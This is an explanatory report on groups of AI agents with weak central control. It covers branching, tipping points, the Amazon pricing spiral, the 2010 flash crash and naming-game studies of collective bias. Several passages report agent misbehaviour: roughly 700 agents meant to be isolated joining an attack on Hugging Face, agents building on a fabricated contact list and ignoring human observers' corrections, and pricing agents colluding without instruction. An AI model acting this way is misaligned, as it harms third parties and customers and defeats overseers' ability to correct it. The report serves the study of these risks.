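# Groups of AI agents with weak central control, and how their interactions amplify small causes

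## Groups of AI agents, central control and amplification

An AI agent is a program that takes actions with tools, over many steps, to pursue a task. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a model trained on vast quantities of text to continue a passage, which people can then instruct in ordinary language. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after it returns an answer, an agent runs in a loop. The model writes out a step, the surrounding software carries it out (by running a command, opening a web page or sending an email, for example), and the result returns to the model as new text, which it uses to write the next step. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study the government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as what distinguishes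 an agent from other systems, however capable their models.

The operator of a group of agents is the person or organisation that starts them and is responsible for them. The operator is not always the company that made the model. For example, an insurer may run its agents on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Operators now run many agents at once, or send one agent into places where other people's agents already act, so testing each agent separately is no longer enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the problem to how agents treat each other's output. A person may query a dubious figure, but an LLM agent typically accepts it and builds on it, as does the next agent. Public concern about such groups grew after July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another joined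 in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Journalists often call such a group a swarm, which CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines as AIs working together towards a shared goal. This report also covers groups without a shared goal, such as the pricing programs of two rival shops, which can still drive each other's prices.

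### Ways to connect agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard arrangements of agents on the same tasks. In the simplest, each agent works alone and a final step gathers the outputs, which in this experiment meant joining them together without comparing them. In a peer-to-peer team, every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds until they settle on an answer. In a coordinated team, an agent or program hands out the work and checks the results, and the workers don't communicate with each other. A hybrid team keeps the coordinator and adds a few direct links between workers.

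The number of possible peer-to-peer links grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, whereas a coordinator needs only one link per worker. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. A coordinator directs the work from one place, but peers use the same messages to communicate and to coordinate, so an outsider has to read the whole conversation to find out who decided something.

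Agents can also interact through a shared store that all of them read and write, such as a folder, a database or a common memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this implicit coordination. One agent writes down a finding and another retrieves it later, without the two communicating directly. Engineers have long called this pattern a blackboard. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes a version in which agents communicate only through the board and keep no memory of their own, because everything they need is on it. A control unit picks which agent acts next. Without that unit, connecting agents to the store is still as easy as connecting them to a coordinator, but nobody checks what goes into it. Notes also stay readable after the agents that wrote them have shut down.

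Guaranteeing that agents have no contact is harder than it sounds, because an operator can switch off messaging between them and still leave them connected through a shared folder. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. It notes in its study that agents working for different people in one company may already interact through documents, calendars and codebases.

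### Weak central control

A group of AI agents is under weak central control when no single party can both see what the whole group does and stop or redirect it. The definition includes both abilities because either one alone achieves little. A moderator who can close accounts but cannot read what the agents send each other learns of problems late. A researcher who reads every public post on someone else's platform cannot stop or redirect the agents.

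Some groups of agents never had central control. When many owners bring their agents to one platform or marketplace, each owner can switch off its own agents but cannot switch off the others or read their instructions. The Australian study classifies such settings by whether the owners share any rules. It uses "federated governance" for platforms or marketplaces where organisations deploy agents under an agreed common framework, and "open environments" for settings where agents meet over public infrastructure with no central governing body. A company can end up in either without noticing. For example, it may build a customer-service agent for human customers and consider the system its own, but the first customer who sends an agent to talk on their behalf adds a member that the company does not govern.

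In other cases the operator deliberately leaves out central control. Researchers do this to find out what interaction alone produces. They own every agent, can usually read every message and could end the run at any moment, but they appoint no coordinator and avoid intervening during the run. Businesses do it for other reasons. Reid and colleagues describe the "collaborative swarm", a team of agents with no centralised control that explores a problem from several angles, and warn that agents in such teams are prone to groupthink and to reinforcing each other's fabrications.

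Control can also be lost when the operator's plan to isolate the agents from each other, or to monitor them, fails. This is probably the worst of the three situations, since the operator goes on acting on a false picture of the group. It also shows why ownership is a poor guide to control. When one company owns all the agents, the group falls under what the study terms singular governance, in which the company has unilateral authority over the whole system. Whether the company can use that authority depends on what it sees and how fast. Even when isolation holds, agents act so quickly that a failure can spread through a group before a human reviewer reaches the relevant page of the log.

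A group of agents can have a coordinator and still lack central control. The coordinator may see only the reports that workers send it, or the group may have come to follow one that the operator never appointed.

### How a small cause grows

Amplification is the growth of a small input, error or preference into a much larger effect through interaction. It does not require a loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions per article from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss works out at only around 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite, but the losses compounded because each rewrite started from the previous one.

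Positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause, makes growth faster. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the sound and sends it back louder. Feedback loops can also damp a disturbance, as a thermostat does. Among agents, the loop usually runs through text or prices. What one agent writes becomes part of what another reads, and the reply becomes part of what the first agent reads next.

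*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents with similar strategies may all move at once because they respond to the same signal, a danger that increases when a few models underlie a vast number of agents. From outside, this resembles a chain reaction, but removing an early mover would distinguish the two. The later agents would then stay put in a chain reaction, whereas agents responding to a common signal would move anyway.

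The branching number of a chain reaction is the average number of further agents that each newly affected agent affects. If every affected agent reaches *k* others and each of those takes up the claim or behaviour with probability *p*, the branching number is *m* = *k* × *p*, and one affected agent leads on average to *m*ⁿ new ones in the *n*th generation. At *m* = 1.2, the twentieth generation has 1.2²⁰, or about 38, new agents, and the chain has affected about 225 in total, including the first agent. At *m* = 0.8, the generations shrink on average, and the whole chain, including the first agent, averages 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. A modest change in *k* or *p* is enough to move a group from one case to the other.

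These are averages, and a single run can differ greatly from them. Suppose the number of others each agent affects follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.2. About 69% of chains that start from one agent then die out on their own, so an operator learns very little from testing such a group once and seeing nothing happen.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) connected six copies of the model grok-4.3, planted one false answer, and counted how many immediate contacts accepted it over 36 invented tasks. The average was 0.667 with two contacts per agent, 1.333 with four, and 1.667 with five. The chance per contact was always one third, so adding links was enough to raise the average above 1. The chance stayed constant because the model followed the stated reliability of its sources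 in all 420 decisions. The false report had a stated reliability of 0.80, while the agents' private sources ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, with two of the six below 0.80. The experiment therefore confirms that the average is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance per contact, but it doesn't estimate how readily agents accept false reports when they aren't given reliability scores.

A chain can also run out of agents. On the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues let run to the end, the false answer reached a third of the other five agents on average, whether each agent had four contacts or five. When every agent is in contact with every other, the whole group hears the claim in the first step, so there is nobody new to tell. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which models how agents' claims give rise to further claims, adds limits that apply to groups of any size, such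 as the amount of text a model can take in and the capacity to communicate. Niu and colleagues derive another limit, which designers can set. If each agent has a fixed message allowance to divide among its contacts, adding contacts does not change the branching number in their basic model, because each link gets weaker.

### Tipping points and mean-field prediction

A branching number treats each contact as a separate chance of spreading a behavior, but an agent often acts only after several others have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this using the example of a riot, where a person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person at 0 starts, which is enough for the person at 1, and those two are enough for the person at 2, until all 100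 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the person at 0 would riot. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, and an observer who interviewed a sample from each could hardly tell them apart.

A tipping point is the level of some quantity, such as the size of a group or the share of adopters, beyond which the group's outcome changes abruptly. Researchers often predict tipping points with mean-field prediction, which calculates a group's behaviour by replacing each agent's many interactions with their average. For example, suppose that in each round every agent consults three others at random and adopts whichever of two options, A or B, most of them favour. If a share *s* of the group favours A, the chance that at least two of the three do is 3*s*² − 2*s*³, and that becomes the new share. A starting share of 45% falls to 43, 39, 34, 26, 17, 8 and 2%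 over seven rounds, while a starting share of 55% rises to 57, 61, 66, 74, 83, 92 and 98%. The tipping point is 50%, and the ten-point difference at the start grows to 96 points.

LLM agents suit this method better than people do because, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) explain in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, a researcher can describe a social situation to a single agent, give it the same prompt 200 times, and measure how often it acts. The weak point of the calculation above is its averaging, which assumes that every agent faces the same mixture of opinion, although some agents in a network have three contacts and others a hundred. Baumann and Starnini found that the model they tested responds differently to the same share of contacts depending on how many contacts it has, so a single average response gives wrong forecasts.

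### Outcomes against the operator

For a group of agents under weak central control, an outcome goes against the agents' creators when it is contrary to the operator's aims, whether or not any agent intended it. The definition relies on the operator's aims because they are usually on record, while intention is hard to establish in a language model. However, it can miss harmful outcomes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of two sellers' agents that match each other's price rises without being told to collude or exchanging messages. Customers pay more and both operators earn more. Nobody chose that outcome and it does harm, but it hardly goes against the operators' aims unless a competition authority investigates.

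Cases this different can be compared by asking four questions: what was the small input, what loop enlarged it, what limited it, and who could have intervened? The department also recounts an incident from a public experiment to which these questions apply. Several agents shared a file system. One invented a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it, and the other agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. This was the small input. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had once existed and had recently become corrupted, and each one that joined the search presumably gave the others another reason to think there was something to find. The spread stopped only when the whole group had joined. People watching the experiment intervened and repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but the agents kept trying to recover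 it.

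## Pricing programs and trading algorithms that reacted to each other

Programs were driving each other to absurd results well before anyone built agents on LLMs. Two cases from 2010 and 2011 are useful because the main programs followed rules simple enough to write in one line, so outsiders could reconstruct much of what happened. In one, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology book past $23 million. In the other, automated traders helped to push American share prices down more than 5% in under five minutes, and economists disagree about how much of the drop one large order caused.

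### The $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 classic by Peter Lawrence. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he thought the prices were a joke until he noticed that both sellers had thousands of customer ratings and that both prices rose the next day.

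The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when the laboratory first looked, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. That was 1.270589 times the cheaper price, and Eisen kept finding the same ratio when he reloaded the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

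Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy while charging only slightly less than its rival. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since a seller who always charges 27% more than a visible rival should sell nothing. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if a customer trusted its better record enough to pay extra. In that case, it needed a price well above what that copy would cost.

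The two rules multiply the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, in every round. Starting from $100, the price is about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $125,000 after thirty. After 52 rounds it is $23.4 million, and after 53 it exceeds the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. If it was near the prices to which the sellers later returned, the climb had lasted about seven weeks, and the price had passed $1,000 before the end of the second week.

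The price rises if the product of the two sellers' price multipliers is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, just as a chain reaction grows or shrinks depending on its branching number. Bordeebook's markup was so large that profnath would have had to undercut its price by more than 21% for the price to fall. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.997 and the price would have halved in about 200 rounds. A false claim passed between agents may die out by luck even when its branching number is above 1, but chance plays no part in this pricing loop, so the two programs were certain to keep raising the price until somebody changed something.

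Nothing inside the loop limited the prices. Neither program needed a sale to raise its price, so the lack of buyers had no effect, and neither did the used copies listed on the same page. Eisen could see both prices but could not change them. Either seller could have ended the spiral at any time by setting a maximum price, and Amazon, which hosted both listings, could presumably have questioned a seven-figure price for a textbook. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's, so its rule was apparently still running and the change on profnath's side had been enough to end the spiral.

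The spiral did little damage, unless one of the sellers missed a customer who would have paid $100. Eisen worried more about deliberate manipulation, because anyone who can predict a competitor's price to five significant digits can also manipulate it. He also doubted that his laboratory had found the only such spiral, and expected stranger patterns where more than two sellers reacted to each other.

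An LLM agent told to "stay just below the cheapest rival" could end up in the same loop. It might balk at a million-dollar textbook, as a person would, but only if it checked whether the price was sensible as well as whether it had followed the instruction.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% on the day amid worries about European government debt. They then fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, published their explanation that autumn in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The investing blog Can Turtles Fly reproduces the executive summary in full in its post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

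The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as insurance, since the gain on the futures offsets losses on the shares if the market falls. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, a mutual fund company, which officials named as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, for this purpose. The program counted how many contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, without considering price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same company had combined manual trading with several programs that did consider price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

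High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at great speed and avoid holding much for long, probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them into a market that was already falling. This trading raised the volume, and because the fund's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster.

A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *h* more times, all within a minute, and that unrelated trading adds *B* contracts a minute. If the last minute's volume was *V*, the next minute's is *B* + 0.09 × (1 + *h*) × *V*. With *h* = 5, the multiplier on *V* is 0.54 and volume settles at slightly more than twice *B*. Once *h* exceeds about 10, the multiplier passes 1 and volume grows every minute until the program has sold all its contracts. The real market was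 more complicated, but the model shows why a 9% rule that looks cautious can lead to faster and faster selling when other programs pass the same contracts around.

In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The regulators' staff described this rapid passing around of contracts as a "hot-potato" effect. In about the same 15 seconds the price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the level that morning. Volume, the only quantity the fund's program measured, was rising sharply even though the buyers it was supposed to indicate had almost gone.

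Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market. When the E-mini became cheap relative to the shares in the index, they bought E-minis and sold the shares. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, lost over 6% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and SPY followed.

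### How much did the sell order cause?

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), responded to the regulators immediately, saying that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market's reputation, but its figures fit the regulators' own. They counted about 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45, which leaves some 40,000 sold afterwards.

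The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will have a smaller share of the current minute's volume whenever trading is increasing. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old minute is only 4.5% of the new one. The rule would therefore produce a small share in the worst minutes even if the program had set off the others' trading. The sales during the recovery are stronger evidence. The program sold more contracts while the market was rising than while it was falling, so its selling cannot have been enough to sink the price by itself.

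Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used about 400,000 trades in individual American stocks to estimate how far large orders move prices. They then scaled the result up to the whole market, adjusting for its much faster trading. By their method, an order of this size should have lowered the price by 0.61%. The usual rule of thumb, that selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 1%, gives 0.03%. The actual fall was 5.12%, more than eight times the higher prediction. Kyle and Obizhaeva expect sales this large several times a year and suspect that most don't cause a crash because the sellers spread them over more time.

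In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved unusually on 6 May. They had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts behind it, for that day and the three days before. They picked out the accounts that traded heavily but ended each day holding little, and labelled the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

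High Frequency Traders tended to sell in seconds when the price fell and buy in seconds when it rose. Market Makers did the opposite, as one would hope in a market that corrects itself. The High Frequency Traders' pattern was the same during the crash as on the days before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, even on 6 May, while long-term sellers outweighed long-term buyers by about 30,000 contracts in the minutes before the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims because prices and holdings affect each other. Their work is not a fully independent check on the regulators' account, because that account drew on an early version of it and some of the team had worked for the CFTC.

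Still, the finding suggests that testing each program separately may not be enough to make a group of them safe. An inspector who studied these traders on 5 May would have seen the same behaviour that accompanied the crash on 6 May. By then, the load on the group had increased and fewer others were willing to buy.

The dispute gained a new possible cause in 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with years of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, a few price steps from where trading was happening, and kept moving them so that they almost never went through. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times. These orders made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders on the exchange's book, according to the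 CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In that settlement, Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

The admission about the imbalance doesn't show that Sarao was necessary for the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steep fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and found little or no relationship between imbalances that far from the current price and what the price did next. They think Sarao is very unlikely to have caused the crash, but they concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were monitoring such imbalances.

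Aldrich and colleagues support the regulators' staff on the main point with a simulation in which a large, fast sale can cause a crash without any news. The risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up available orders to slower investors who buy for the long term. As the slower investors leave, the market approaches a tipping point where an ordinary disturbance can grow into a collapse. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets also broke down, leaving the seller to rely on whatever buyers remained on one exchange. It shows that such an event can be extremely costly for the seller, so the fund may have been among the victims of its own program.

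The sell order probably triggered the fall, but the price dropped several times further than an order of that size should move it, and the reactions of other traders are the best explanation for the difference. No one can test this by rerunning the afternoon without the order, as an experimenter could with a group of agents. Each trader also had only partial information, because the exchange publishes the orders nearest the current price but not who placed them, and the rest of the market did not know the size of the fund's total order.

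### Why a five-second pause may have worked

Many traders give exchanges stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order, which pushes it down further. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that, to interrupt this loop, the Chicago exchange's software halts trading when a cascade of stop orders would carry the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, that range was six index points either way, or a little under 0.6% at the day's low. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a new starting price, as it does at the beginning of each trading day, and ordinary trading resumes.

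The five-second pause was too short for most people to act, but it was a long time for a program. The hot-potato trading had to stop, and new buy orders could accumulate instead of being filled one at a time by the selling. The regulators' staff and CME Group both credit the pause with letting buyers return.

The order of events fits that explanation, but the pause wasn't the only change. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash began, and then fell further behind. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could not trust the prices on their screens, and come back when they could tell old prices from new ones. Or the delays may have been only a result of frantic trading. Aldrich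 and colleagues call their observations preliminary and leave open whether the pause was necessary for the labels to appear. The regulators' staff did not regard data delays as the primary cause of the crash.

A different kind of pause made things worse in the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move, so that staff could check the data and how much the firm stood to lose. Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but at about 2:45, just as the E-mini was about to recover, a great many of them happened together. Some firms then withdrew from trading altogether. Orders to sell at any price met almost no buyers, and some were filled at stub quotes, token offers as low as a penny that market makers post only because they must quote some price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went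 from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50.

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, were made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled those trades but let stand the ones made at prices closer to the 2:40 price.

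Pausing trading had opposite effects depending on who paused. The exchange's pause stopped all the E-mini traders at once and still let them place orders for the restart. Firms that paused separately removed buyers from the market while sellers kept trading. Designers of an emergency stop for a group of AI agents face a similar choice between halting the whole group and letting members drop out one by one.

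The United States already had circuit breakers that halt trading across all its markets, but the fall on 6 May wasn't large enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, starting with those in the S&P 500. If a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every American exchange, so that sellers could not move their orders to one that was still open. The regulators' staff also raised the possibility of forbidding only trades outside a set price band. That would have prevented the one-cent Accenture trade without stopping anyone from buying at $39.

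## Agents that settle on a shared word

Researchers can rerun a group of LLM agents hundreds of times, which they can't do with a market crash. Many use the naming game, which goes back to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how a vocabulary can organise itself. The players have to agree on a name, with nobody in charge of choosing one. No name is better than another, so if groups keep ending up with the same one, the reason lies in the agents and how they interact.

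### How the game works

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. A program picks two agents at random and gives both the same short list of letters, shuffled separately for each agent. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each then learns the other's choice, and the program picks another pair.

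When agents choose at random among ten letters, a pair matches one time in ten, so each agent loses 35 points per turn on average. Once the whole group uses one letter, every agent gains 100 points per turn. But the prompt doesn't tell the agents to aim for this. It describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asks what Player 1 should pick to collect the most points. It includes Player 1's last five turns, with both letters and the points for each. It doesn't mention a group, and the model cannot tell that Player 2 is usually a different agent from one turn to the next.

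Ashery and colleagues guarded against details that could have produced a false result. They had the model give its answer before its reasons, so the reasons could not influence the answer. They also tested each model on the rules and the record of past turns, and the models nearly always got more than 80% of the questions right. Llama 2, the oldest, did worst at counting how often a player had chosen a letter.

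The experiment used three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of each model went from near-random choices to using a single letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds, where a round is as many pairings as there are agents. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from the whole alphabet also agreed on one letter.

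### Where the group's preference comes from

Groups settle on some letters far more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups settled on A. This is unsurprising, because a single agent with no record of past turns picks A far more often than any other letter.

When Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M, the result was harder to explain. Asked 10,000 times for a first pick, Llama 3.1 chose M 5,079 times, close enough to half that the difference could be chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. This is collective bias, a group preference that differs from what the members choose when asked alone.

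In the early turns, Llama 3.1 agents whose first letter matched their partner's named it again 99.4% of the time, and those whose first letter didn't match switched to the other 97.3% of the time. If agents always did this, the group would never agree, because mismatched pairs would swap letters, matched pairs would keep theirs, and the number of agents using each letter would stay the same.

The balance shifts because agents treat the two letters differently once they have longer records. After failing once with each letter, an agent that had tried M first returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q first returned to Q only 45% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. Averaged over the most likely records, agents chose M on their third turn 56% of the time.

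A six-point tilt is small, but it reinforces itself. The more agents name M, the more often M matches, and agents almost never abandon a letter that has just matched. Their records therefore fill up with successful uses of M until every agent names M.

The strength of the effect depends on the model and on the names the agents choose between. All 40 groups of Llama 3 agents chose M, as did 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups, but only 26 of the 40 Claude groups did. A fair coin tossed 40 times would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a collective bias in Claude is weak. Llama 3 groups always picked X over Y and Alice over Bob, but they split 24 to 16 between F and J, which could easily be chance.

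Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. For this test they replaced the letters with two meaningless strings, and the model initially had almost no preference between them. By the second turn it favoured one of them 63% of the time, so instruction training is probably not the source of the bias.

### How few agents can overturn a shared word

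Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group keeps its shared word. They filled every agent's record with successful uses of one letter and added a committed minority of agents that name the other letter on every turn. Ordinary agents sometimes switch letters after a mismatch, but committed agents never do, so mismatches between them can only move the group toward the minority's letter. The group stays mixed if there are too few committed agents, but above a certain number, all the others adopt that letter.

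The table gives the smallest committed minority that won. All four models favour M as a group, at least slightly.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a group starting with complete agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Claude needed the same number of committed agents in both directions, which fits its weak preference. Sixteen out of 24 agents are a majority. In experiments with people, the threshold has been about 25%.

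These numbers are rough because they come from ten runs per setting, or three for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also had shorter memories and were in a larger group. For the other three models, a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) similarly reports that six committed agents in a group of 24 replaced an established name after 162 interactions.

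### From two agents to a million

These results are for groups of a few dozen agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-word game at many group sizes, from two agents to a million according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London. They used Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Llama 3.1. They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a test set for social stereotypes, such as *man* and *woman* or *old* and *young*.

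Running a million live agents would have cost far too much, so Flint and colleagues replaced the models with a lookup table. An agent's choice depends only on its record of up to five turns, and each turn has four possible outcomes, since each player names one of two words. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible records, including the empty one. They gave each record to the model, noted the probability it gave each word, and had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities.

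The shortcut seems sound. In a preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table for Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 records. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for only four records, and chance alone would produce about three. The simulated groups also matched groups of live agents in three test cases.

In groups of 24, interaction distorted the agents' own preferences in three ways:

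- **Amplified.** Llama and GPT-4o agents lean towards *Mexican* over *American* on their first pick, and their groups settle on *Mexican* more often than that lean alone would suggest.
- **Created from nothing.** The same two models have no first-pick preference between *White* and *African*, but their groups favour *African*.
- **Reversed.** Both models lean towards *straight* over *gay* when they have no record, and their groups settle on *gay*.

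The traditional mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. LLM agents can also produce the other two because their response to a record need not agree with their first pick. This also makes the result hard to predict from the first pick. The four models start with nearly identical leanings between *her* and *his*, yet groups of Phi-4 and Qwen agents settle on *her*, while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settle on *his*.

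Group size also changes the outcome. Llama's reversal from *straight* to *gay* appears only in groups of six or more, so an operator who tested the agents alone, in pairs and in teams of five would not see it.

For every model and pair of words, larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o groups chose *African* over *White* in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. Flint and colleagues define the critical size as the group size beyond which every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. It was two for Llama agents choosing between *short* and *tall*, and about ten thousand for Qwen agents choosing between *Black* and *White*. These figures come from simulations, so a group above its critical size could still produce a very rare exception.

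A few groups never agreed on a word. Large groups of Llama agents kept using a mix of *old* and *young*, and of *less* and *more*.

The share of committed agents needed to replace a word also depends on the size of the group. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), this share rose or fell as the group grew, depending on the model and the words, and then levelled off. For one pair of words in a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to replace one word with the other, but 63% was too few to do the reverse. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents with the lookup tables from the four models. When any agent could meet any other, replacing the group's preferred word typically took 17% of the agents for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for Qwen. Replacing the less preferred word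 took 10% for GPT-4o, 0.2% (about 20 agents) for Llama, 26% for Phi-4 and 23% for Qwen. Fewer may be enough if they hold well-connected positions in a network.

### Why large groups become predictable

Flint and colleagues explain the pattern with a mean-field prediction. In the earlier example, where agents consulted three others, the calculation tracked only one number, the share of the group that favoured A. Here it has to track the share of agents with each of the 1,365 possible records.

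Let *x*ᵢ be the share of agents with record *i*, and *q*(*i*) the probability, from the lookup table, that such an agent names the first word. If the program draws two agents at random from a very large group, the chance that the first has record *i* and the second has record *j* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. They both name the first word with probability *q*(*i*) × *q*(*j*), and the other three combinations follow in the same way. Each combination turns record *i* into a particular new record. Write *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) for the chance that the new record is *k*. The share of agents with record *k* then changes at the rate

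d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts the agents that lose record *k*, because every turn rewrites a record. The double sum counts the agents that gain it, across all possible pairings. An agent whose record stays the same appears in both terms and cancels out.

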